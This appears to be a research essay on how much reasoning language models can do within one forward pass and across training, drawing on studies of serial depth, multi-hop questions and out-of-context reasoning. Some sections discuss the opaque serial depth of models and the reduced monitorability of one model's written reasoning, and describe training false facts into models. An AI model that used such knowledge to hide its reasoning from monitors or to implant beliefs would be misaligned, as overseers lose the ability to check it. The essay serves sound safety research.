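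The estimate for Astra depends heavily on an assumption about how it would do on long tasks. The model got at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted slope a was only −0.276, so shallow that Astra had a 50 per cent horizon of 2.5 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of one minute. To get a more sensible curve, the paper added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the 50 per cent horizon to about 19 minutes.

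A reader asked what evidence supported this assumption. The authors replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would very probably fail longer ones. They also varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks and got median horizons from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. For the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, the post gives Astra a median horizon of only 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the tasks Astra has mastered. Astra's accuracy improved so much on so many benchmarks that it clearly does more without writing than GPT-5.5, but the difference in minutes is not yet known.

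A time horizon also does not measure the number of inferences. Subramani thinks the trivia questions that Astra gets wrong would take people who know the relevant facts less than two minutes to answer, although Astra's estimated horizon is many times longer. A mathematics problem may take a person half an hour because they try several approaches in turn, whereas a network could try them in parallel.

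One of the benchmarks measures steps directly. The model has to follow a chain of up to ten links, and Astra made no mistakes, while GPT-5.5 scored 63 per cent. The links are in the prompt, so the benchmark is more like Greenblatt's test with tables than his questions about stored facts.

### What is known about Astra's design

Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it is a looped transformer. The news outlet The Information reported that it was looped about two days before its release, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, discussed it in September 2026. Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of the computation in its current models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A looped network would fit that statement, but as Raschka points out, so would an ordinary one with up to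 twice as many layers as GPT-4. He considers looping highly likely, but thinks Astra owes its success mainly to better training methods and data.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, but does not mention looping. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research says the cause of the change is unclear and that public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence, and objects that this does not explain how the model performs more steps.

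Looping could help even without making the computation deeper. Raschka's main example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, so it performs as many layers of computation in sequence as an ordinary 44-layer network. But its early layers run again, so they can supply a fact about a bridge entity on the second pass, as in the small experiments on two-hop questions. If Astra is looped, that is another reason, besides its post-training, why its results are a poor guide to base models of the ordinary design.

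### What a fixed number of layers allows

Within a forward pass, an ordinary network can't send results from a higher layer back to a lower one, so its number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this limit. They divide the network's calculation into simple operations on at most two numbers each. For example, adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two results. They then mark the points where a person could read the network's output, which are the tokens in an ordinary language model. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between such points, using the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Finding that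 circuit is generally infeasible, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest they examined to 11,662 for the largest.

Redwood Research gives a rule of thumb for a standard network with L layers, an internal state of d numbers and a text of T tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17).

The brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a state of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60, but doubling the number of layers, or running them twice, doubles the depth. If a model could feed its internal state back in place of written tokens, the depth would be multiplied by the number of times it did so. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth has grown only slowly in models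 with published weights.

They also defined their version of the measure so that ordinary post-training does not change it. A base model therefore has the same limit on unwritten steps as the assistant developers make from it, although their test scores may differ. A depth of several thousand means several thousand operations such as single additions, and recalling one fact takes many of these. A network may also use little of the depth it has.

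*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines how many layers a hop needs. The researchers trained small networks to answer questions about 250 invented people, such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. A three-layer network got 96 per cent of two-hop questions right, a four-layer network got 100 per cent of three-hop questions right, and a five-layer network got 95 per cent of four-hop questions right. In a 12-layer network trained on four-hop questions, the earliest layers found the first person in the chain and later layers found the others in order.

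So a network needs about one extra layer per hop, at least in such a tiny world. Large language models have dozens of layers, so they probably don't fail at four hops just because they run out of layers. They may need several layers for each recall, since they store far more facts, but Opus 4.5 managed most four-hop chains when it could read the facts in the prompt. It seems more likely that training has not taught them to arrange their stored facts so that they can use the result of one recall in the next.

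Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops. For a network with H attention heads per layer (the parts that carry information between tokens), a state of d numbers and p bits per number, they show that for some sets of relations

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The theorem rules out unlimited chains in a network of fixed size, but it places no practical limit on short ones. The paper's 12-layer network has 12 heads per layer and a state of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The proof also assumes that the person in the question does not affect where the network retrieves information from. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem of how many layers a short chain needs.

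### Why links in the prompt are easier to follow

When all the links are in the prompt, a network may need far fewer layers than hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task with strings of letters. The first hop goes from the last letter of the string to that letter's previous occurrence, then to the letter right after it. The next hop starts from there. In "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the final "a" to the "b" after the previous "a", and the second goes from that "b" to the "c" after the previous "b".

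A network can do k hops of this task in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down, because it works on all the letters at once instead of following the hops one by one. It first computes where one hop leads from every letter. In the next layer, it looks up the destination of each destination, which gives two hops. The next layer gives four hops, and the one after that gives eight. When Sanford and colleagues trained networks on the task, four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, which matches the formula.

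The trick does not carry over easily to stored facts. When the prompt asks where the literature laureate of Taylor Swift's birth year was born, it contains neither 1989 nor Cela, so the network cannot start on the later hops until it has finished the first. It could start earlier only if training had already taught it a combined fact, such as where each year's laureate was born. So Astra's perfect score on ten-link chains in the prompt does not mean that it could make a ten-hop deduction from stored facts.

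### What a longer chain costs in training

Since small networks can follow a four-hop chain, the next question is what they need to see in training to learn it. Yao and colleagues trained 12-layer networks from scratch on descriptions of 500 invented people, connected by 20 relations, along with multi-hop questions and their answers. The networks learned only by predicting every next token, as a base model does. The researchers then asked new questions about the same facts. They increased the number of training questions in large steps until the networks succeeded:

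| Questions | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% | not tested |
| Three hops | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| Four hops | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 6.3% |

Each extra hop required about ten times as many training questions. The researchers call this exponential growth, although they had data for only three chain lengths. They traced it to the number of ways to combine the relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops.

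These results partly support both sides of the dispute. The networks learned from next-token prediction alone, with no worked steps. They could answer four-hop questions after seeing only an eighth of them, so they had clearly learned a method and not just a list of answers. But they needed an enormous amount of practice on exactly this kind of question. With a million four-hop examples, they still failed almost completely. Ordinary text uses far more than 20 relations, and people who write about a chain of four facts usually mention the ones in between.

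Teaching the networks two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones greatly reduced the amount of training data they needed, to 100,000 four-hop questions plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start helped much less, and the networks still needed 2,000,000 four-hop questions. Pre-training is closer to the mixture, since developers do not usually sort web pages by how many inferences they require.

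Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a 2019 base model already trained on web text. It also needed 200,000 questions for three hops and 2,000,000 for four. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and it encodes word order differently from the networks trained from scratch, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pre-training. The result does show that learning to predict web text had not given GPT-2 a general method for chaining facts that it could simply apply to new ones.

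## Whether conclusions are drawn during training from scattered documents

A network that can combine only two or three facts per answer could still reach conclusions that depend on many more if it had already combined some of them during training. It could then recall a conclusion that no document states, just as it recalls facts from documents.

Training could in principle also build on conclusions the model has already stored. If training had combined "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C", then training on a document stating "C implies D" could add "A implies D". Repeating this could extend the chain further without any forward pass having to follow all of it.

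Models don't store every conclusion that follows from their training documents. The models did no better than chance on the two-hop question, though they would have had the answer stored if they had combined Russ's marriage to Hay with Hay's birthplace during training. But models do store some conclusions that no document states, and the best evidence for this involves induction.

### An unnamed city

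In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could use hints scattered across many documents to work out a fact missing from its training data. They mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already post-trained, and fine-tuned them through OpenAI's service.

In one task, five codes stand for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training document gives the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another city. For example, one puts City 50337 about 11,800 km from Santiago, and another puts it north of Kinshasa. No document identifies City 50337 as Paris, but every document begins with instructions that the codes stand for real cities, which narrows the possible answers.

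The researchers used only named cities at least 2,000 km from the coded one, so that a nearby city could not reveal its location. They also shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km, so that the model could not match it to one it had memorised. With 500 named cities per code and five wordings of each question, there were 5,045 documents per code. The model trained on each document once.

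Then they asked questions without putting any distances in the prompt. Asked which city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten training runs, compared with 20 per cent for picking one of the five cities at random. When they asked which of five dishes from neighbouring countries was common in the city, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent. GPT-4 did much better.

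The models did not use the hidden location consistently. GPT-3.5's predicted distances to new faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, but it did worse on cities within 2,000 km, including the real city. A model could therefore identify City 50337 as Paris and still misjudge how far it is from Paris. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble producing distances shorter than those in training. Using famous cities made the task easier, because a model that has placed the city roughly in northern France will probably guess Paris.

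### Many clues to one fact

A single distance restricts City 50337 to a circle on the map. A second narrows its location to at most two points, and a third usually determines which is right. Each distance is evidence about the same unknown location, and none depends on a conclusion drawn from another, so more documents strengthen the evidence without making the chain of reasoning longer. This is induction of one hidden fact, and even perfect success at it would not show that a model can make a chain of deductions.

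The network doesn't have to do this geometry explicitly either. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted distances match the training data, and a representation of City 50337 that resembles the one for Paris would fit well. Treutlein and colleagues count the food question as two hops because the model must first get from the city to its country. But if "City 50337" works like another name for Paris, the question is no harder than asking what people eat in Paris.

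To test whether GPT-3.5 could locate the city while answering, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt and allowed no written reasoning. It did no better than the baseline, and going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped. A model that can't find the city with the distances in its prompt is unlikely to find it by recalling them from its weights, so they conclude that fine-tuning probably stored the location. Wang, Engels and Clive-Griffin, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, describe models as combining the scattered observations when they answer. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a forward pass still has to apply whatever training stored, but the failure with the prompt suggests that most of the deduction happens during training.

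Deduction shows the opposite pattern. Evans notes that GPT-4 easily concludes B when "A implies B" and "A" are both in the prompt, whereas models often fail to combine premises from separate training documents. The training loss could explain this. Storing the location of City 50337 helps a model predict thousands of documents, so training pushes the weights towards storing it. Storing B doesn't help it predict either "A implies B" or "A", so training does little to make the model store a conclusion that follows from its documents without summarising them.

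The other tasks in the study mostly fit this account. In one, each document reports a single toss of a coin that lands on one side 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling those two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. All the models answered 80 per cent when asked, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave that answer a higher probability. The researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Training had combined evidence from many documents, but again without a chain of deductions.

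In another task, models learned functions such as x + 14 from separate pairs of inputs and outputs. They could then write definitions for most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones. They could also work backwards from an output to an input, which may seem surprising given the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models were applying an existing ability to invert functions.

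The task closest to deduction has eight hidden variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each document states whether a sum of four, five or six variables is odd or even. The values can be deduced from these sums by elimination, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent. Results with Llama 3 were similar. However, the same variable can appear more than once in a sum, and pairs cancel out. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1, so a single document with that sum reveals C. If the three lengths are equally common, about 6 per cent of the documents, or roughly 1,900 of the 32,000, each reveal a variable on their own. The results are therefore weak evidence that a long elimination took place during training.

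A reader of *Connecting the Dots* on the discussion forum LessWrong thought such learned concepts could almost certainly build on each other, and found the idea alarming. That would be a chain of deductions, which none of these tasks requires. A test for this could add a sixth coded city and give its distances only to the other five, so that the model would have to locate those five before it could find the sixth.

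### Orders learned from neighbouring pairs

A model trained only on comparisons between neighbouring items can also learn their overall order, and its answers can then look like long deductions. *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. These names refer to base versions, although the question-and-answer format with system prompts would suit post-trained ones. The researchers added new tokens to each model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those tokens, so the model had to rely on whatever logical ability it already had.

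The training data included nine statements about the order of ten items: v1 is smaller than v2, v2 is smaller than v3, and so on up to v10. Together they imply 36 more, such as that v1 is smaller than v10. To reach that conclusion by following the links, a model would need to recall all nine statements and combine them in eight steps.

With only these statements, Llama scored at least 97 per cent on the implied comparisons. But it also accepted practically every reversed comparison, such as that v2 is smaller than v1, so it had only learned to say that the relation holds. Shaki and colleagues therefore added statements about other properties of the relation, including some that say it does not hold. The models then got this share of new questions right, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

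| Links between the items | Order, Llama | Order, Mistral | Equality, Llama | Equality, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 56% | 57% | 52% |
| 3 | 55% | 58% | 55% | 51% |
| 4 | 61% | 52% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 65% | 58% | not tested | not tested |
| 6 | 65% | 65% | not tested | not tested |
| 7 | 76% | 64% | not tested | not tested |
| 8 | 90% | 75% | not tested | not tested |
| 9 | 90% | 94% | not tested | not tested |

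Accuracy rose as the chain got longer for the order, although it fell for equality. If the models had followed the links one by one, it should have fallen for both. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the models compare items roughly, as if they were numbers, so that items far apart are easier to distinguish. People also compare two numbers faster and more accurately when the difference is large. The learned representations of the ten items formed a pattern resembling the one for the numbers from 0 to 99.

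A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each item has a position on a line, one unit from its neighbours, with a random error of standard deviation σ. Then the probability of correctly comparing two items d links apart is

P(correct) = Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 5, this gives 61 per cent for two links and 90 per cent for nine, which matches Llama's scores at both ends, though it is too high in the middle.

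The ten positions thus determine all 45 comparisons, including the 36 that training never stated, so the model needs no chain of deductions to make any of them. In the published version of the paper, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers conclude that the core reasoning happens during training. The comparison with prompting again supports this conclusion. When the statements were in the prompt and Llama had to answer immediately, it scored only 37 to 39 per cent on the implied comparisons.

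This method works for orders because a model can place every item on one scale. It doesn't help with the chain from Taylor Swift to 1989 to Cela to Iria Flavia, where each link is a different relation. The results for equality are also discouraging. A model could represent equal items by placing them close together, and the learned representations did form such groups, but accuracy still fell to about chance.

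Shaki and colleagues also tested symmetry by training the models on statements that one item equals another, then asking about the reverse. Llama got between 62 and 75 per cent right, depending on the version of the test. Mistral got 65 per cent with the bare statements but less than half with the added ones. The researchers take Llama's success as a sign that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is". But their questions name both items and need only a yes or no answer, which is easier than producing a missing name.

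### Real rules and arbitrary ones

A model that appears to deduce by extending a rule to new cases may extend an arbitrary rule just as readily. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divided invented people into five groups. In one version, the training data gave each person's city, which was different for each group, but gave the language of only a fifth of the people. If Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris, the model should infer that Raul speaks French.

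Other versions pair things that have no such connection, such as countries with programming languages or sports with kinds of music. One pairs each city with the wrong language, for example Paris with Japanese. The researchers fine-tuned five models whose names are those of base versions, and checked where the expected answer ranked among ten candidates. A score of 0 means that it always came first:

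| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

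Ranking all ten candidates at random would give an average of 4.5. Only five are colours, the right kind of answer, so a model that ranked the colours first but in random order would average 2. Half of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairs are below 1, so those models had clearly learned the pairing. Scores such as Mistral's 2.10 and OLMo's 1.84 give little sign of learning. As few as four examples per group could be enough to learn the pairing.

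Huang and colleagues argue that the right answers and the false ones come from one mechanism. They analysed a one-layer network and found that training favours a solution in which a certain matrix has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when rows repeat the same pattern. As a simplified example, take a table with a row for Alice and a row for Raul, and columns for "lives in Paris" and "codes in Java". Alice has a 1 in both columns. Raul has a 1 for Paris and an unknown value x for Java. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is

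√(5 − 2x + x²).

This is about 2.24 when x is 0 and exactly 2 when x is 1, so the favoured solution makes Raul a Java programmer. The calculation is the same whether or not living in Paris is related to programming in Java.

A valid conclusion is not enough to show that a model made a deduction. The model could produce "Raul speaks French" by applying a general rule it had learned, or by copying the pattern of other people in Paris. A convincing experiment must also include arbitrary pairings and show that the model extends the valid rule but not the arbitrary one.

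I think "hallucination" is too harsh a word for the false answers. If every Parisian whose programming language is known uses Java, guessing Java for the next one is reasonable induction. The evidence for a single mechanism is stronger in the one-layer network than in the large models, which learned the real pairing better than almost all the arbitrary ones. The large models probably already associated Paris with French, and may have made a separate inference from that knowledge.

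### Consequences of a planted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained false facts into a model and then asked it about things that would be different if those facts were true. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is post-trained, although they call it their "base model" because they started from it. For each of 24 facts, they generated about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat it as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained the model on the mix with the usual next-token loss.

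One planted fact is that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The examples in the paper lie at these distances from it, counting each combination with another known fact as one step:

| Test | Route from the planted fact | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Write a recipe page or code for a smart oven | Use 450°F as the temperature | 0 |
| Describe safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens | Ovens run hotter, so staff need more protection | 1 to 2 |
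| Estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget | Ovens run hotter, so they wear out sooner, so the bakery spends more | about 3 |

The trained model usually answered in line with the planted fact on all three kinds of test, except when the fact was blatantly false. But even a false law of gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Getting from the law to those estimates takes at least two steps, for instance from the law to unstable orbits and from unstable orbits to fewer planets.

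A three-step inference would be longer than any other in these experiments, but there is little reason to think the model made it during training. The researchers asked for the budget as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so the model could write down the intermediate steps. A model that was only told the false fact in its prompt also applied it in all three kinds of test. It can't have stored the consequences beforehand, so it must have worked them out while answering, and the trained model could have done the same.

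The documents may also have stated some of the consequences. Slocum and colleagues generated them from a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, including its "potential implications". If a document described hotter bakery kitchens, the model could answer the question about safety rules by recalling it. Varied documents also produced broader effects than paraphrases of the description. That could be because variety helps a model generalise, or because varied documents state more of the consequences.

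The team also tried a method that edits a model's weights to change individual statements. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Changing a stored premise therefore does not automatically update what follows from it. Training on documents was more successful, but it also left contradictions. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If training had worked out the consequences of the new law throughout the model's knowledge, the model should not have given both answers.

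Longer written reasoning rarely resolved such conflicts. The researchers planted facts in Qwen3-32B, a post-trained reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, it acknowledged that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Planted facts also withstood challenges better than facts supplied in the prompt, as *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found. However, a model can stick to a fact without inferring anything from it.

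### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pre-training

All these experiments fine-tune a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning changes weights by the same basic procedure as pre-training, so the experiments are good evidence that training can store a conclusion no document states, but weak evidence of how often ordinary pre-training does so.

The clues in the city task are much more concentrated than they may be on the web. A fifth of the documents concern City 50337, and they all use the same code for it. On the web, the clues to a hidden fact may be spread over a handful of pages among billions, under different names and surrounded by irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues tested a slightly more realistic case, in which two hidden functions had no names. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but were poor at identifying the two functions,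 though still better than the baseline. The researchers expect that the irrelevant text in realistic data could make such inferences harder, and that the variety of that data could make them easier.

It also matters when in training the documents appear. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Santiago and Kinshasa are before it was trained on anything about City 50337. A network near the end of pre-training is in a similar position, but one near the beginning hasn't yet learned the locations it would need to place the city.

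The studies also differ in how closely they resemble pre-training. Slocum and colleagues come closest in form because they mixed whole documents into web text, but they started from a post-trained model, and half of their training documents were about one fact. Treutlein and colleagues trained only on the answers in a chat format. Huang and colleagues probably used base models, but trained them on a small set of artificial facts. Shaki and colleagues are furthest from pre-training because they changed only the representations of new tokens, while pre-training changes all the weights.

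For closer evidence, Evans points to work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who pre-trained networks from scratch on synthetic data. According to Shaki and colleagues' summary of one of these studies, a network that had learned invented biographies could determine whether a person was born in an even year, after extra training on such questions. But when a question required comparing or subtracting stored values, the network did only marginally better than guessing, with or without extra training. Pre-training had stored the facts in the biographies, but not the answers to the comparison and subtraction questions or a reliable way to work them out.

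## What base models can deduce when they write the steps out

The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can do in sequence in one forward pass, but it can get past this limit by writing steps down. When it writes an intermediate result as a token, the next pass takes that token in at the first layer. A 32-layer network that writes 100 tokens before it answers can carry a result through about 3,200 layers in sequence, and writing more tokens increases that number.

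For example, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked a model to work out (7 − 4) × 7. To answer immediately, it would have had to subtract and multiply in a single pass. Instead it wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and then that 3 × 7 = 21, so each step required only one operation on numbers already in the text.

Writing the steps out also helps a model use stored facts. Small networks failed to find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, Hay, because they had learned to look it up from her name, and writing the intermediate step puts that name into the text. But written mistakes also enter the next pass. A model that writes 7 − 4 = 2 will probably go on to get 14 unless something later in the text exposes the error.

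### Proofs in invented words

*Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on logic problems about creatures with made-up names, so that nothing the models had read about real animals could help. In one problem, the model has to prove that Sally is dull. Sally is a brimpus and every brimpus is a grimpus, so she is a grimpus. Every grimpus is dull, so she is dull. The model is also told that every brimpus is rainy, along with other facts the proof doesn't need, so it has to choose which facts to use.

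A program translated each sentence of the answer into formal logic and accepted the proof only if valid steps led from the premises to the goal. This is much stricter than checking only the last line. In one problem, Max is a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and the model has to prove that he is a gorpus. GPT-3.5 wrote without justification that he was a tumpus, then used a fact about rompuses to reach the right conclusion.

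Of the four models, LLaMA 65B was a base model, GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 were post-trained, and Google first published PaLM as a base model. Each prompt contained eight solved examples. When the examples used the same rule of deduction as the problem, most of the models applied each of six rules reasonably well, and LLaMA did about as well as PaLM, which is eight times its size.

The researchers then left the required rule out of the examples. The models could still join statements with "and", split joined statements apart, and add an alternative with "or". To some extent, they could also apply a general rule to a particular case. None of them managed proof by cases or used proof by contradiction, although GPT-3.5 solved some of the contradiction problems with a different valid rule. Both kinds of proof require supposing something that may be false and following its consequences. Saparov and colleagues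 concluded that pre-training had not been enough to teach the models to do this.

That would be a serious weakness in messy situations, where choosing between explanations often means supposing each one in turn. But the result is somewhat weaker evidence about LLaMA than it seems, because none of the eight proofs in its prompt used the rule that the problem required. A base model continues a text in the style it has been given, so LLaMA may have been able to use the rule but assigned such a proof a low probability. This can't fully explain the result, because the prompts for proof by cases could include examples of proof by contradiction, and vice versa, so many of them would have shown the model how to suppose something.

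The models also became less accurate as the required proof grew to five steps. Accuracy generally fell about as much whether the examples had two steps or as many as the required proof, so the length itself seems to have been the problem. Unfamiliar combinations of rules caused less trouble than expected. On problems that required several rules, accuracy was usually about the same whether each example showed only one rule or combined several.

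So by 2023 a base model could write short, valid proofs that it could not have memorised. But the problems supplied every premise and stated the conclusion, so the model only had to find the steps between them. To work out a hidden truth, a model must also decide what to conclude and which of many known facts are relevant.

### What a model can solve in many attempts

Base models of 2025 and 2026 solve much harder problems when they write the steps out, but usually less reliably than versions trained further with reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model is adjusted to make the correct solutions more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this creates an ability to reason or only draws out what the base model could already do.

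Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of about 92 per cent. In practice, researchers generate n solutions, count the c correct ones and calculate

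1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. If one solution in four is right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, while its trained version solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. On a single attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 5 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

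Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern when they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
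| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training more than doubled the single-attempt success rate but did not increase the share of Omni-MATH problems that the model could solve at all, and longer training reduced that share. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. They saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, but the starting models in those tests had already been post-trained.

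A model given many attempts can solve a problem by guessing, which is a difficulty for this argument. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and some of these curves allow 1,024 attempts. A program that picked answers at random would solve a problem within that many attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. In an easier set of school problems, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that seemed easy to guess, and then found correct reasoning for five of six, leaving aside one unclear case.

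Even reading the solutions doesn't entirely settle the matter. The paper prints one from Qwen2.5-7B as an example of correct reasoning. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all of four given items, and the model gives the right answer, 73. But it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the error cancels out only because it then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

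In the same solution, the model's first attempt produced a negative number of residents. It wrote that this was impossible, started again, reached the false equation 900 = 1924, and started a third time. So a base model can detect a contradiction in its own writing and start over, a possibility that the simplest argument from compounding error leaves out. The researchers generated 2,048 samples for each of the hardest problems and picked this solution from among them, so it isn't evidence that the model does this often.

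### Getting better answers without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning from base models by changing only how they sampled text. Their method favours solutions with a high overall probability under the model. It samples a solution x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for x and α is usually 4.

Favouring the most probable token at each step can lead to a different choice from favouring the most probable whole solution. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, while another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. The second opening is more probable, at 0.6, and raising the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power makes it even more likely to be chosen. Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to the fourth power instead gives 0.4⁴ = 0.0256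 for the first opening and 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 for the second, so the first is chosen 84 per cent of the time. Favouring probable whole solutions can therefore avoid a probable opening that leads to no single solution with a high probability.

Nobody can list all possible solutions, so the software writes a block of text, then repeatedly picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. Each time, it keeps or discards the new version based on how probable the old and new versions are. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary writing, though *Power-SMC* (2026) achieves comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

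On MATH500, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling, 74.8 per cent with the new method and 78.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. On a set of programming problems, the new method beat a version trained only on mathematics. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the third "base model" in the study, is post-trained, so its results aren't evidence about base models.

Karan and Du conclude that base models reason much better than their usual scores suggest. For MATH500 this is convincing, since the method uses neither new training nor an answer checker. However, favouring probable tokens at each step alone raised the score to 69.0 per cent, an increase about two thirds as large as the one from reinforcement learning. Much of the base model's apparent weakness was therefore due to sampling too many improbable tokens.

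### The few choices a base model gets wrong

Another way to find out what reinforcement learning adds is to build a hybrid in which the base model writes most of the text and the trained model intervenes occasionally. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences written by trained models into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found an adjustment to the base model's internal state that made it take that kind of step. They used the trained model to choose which adjustment to apply and when.

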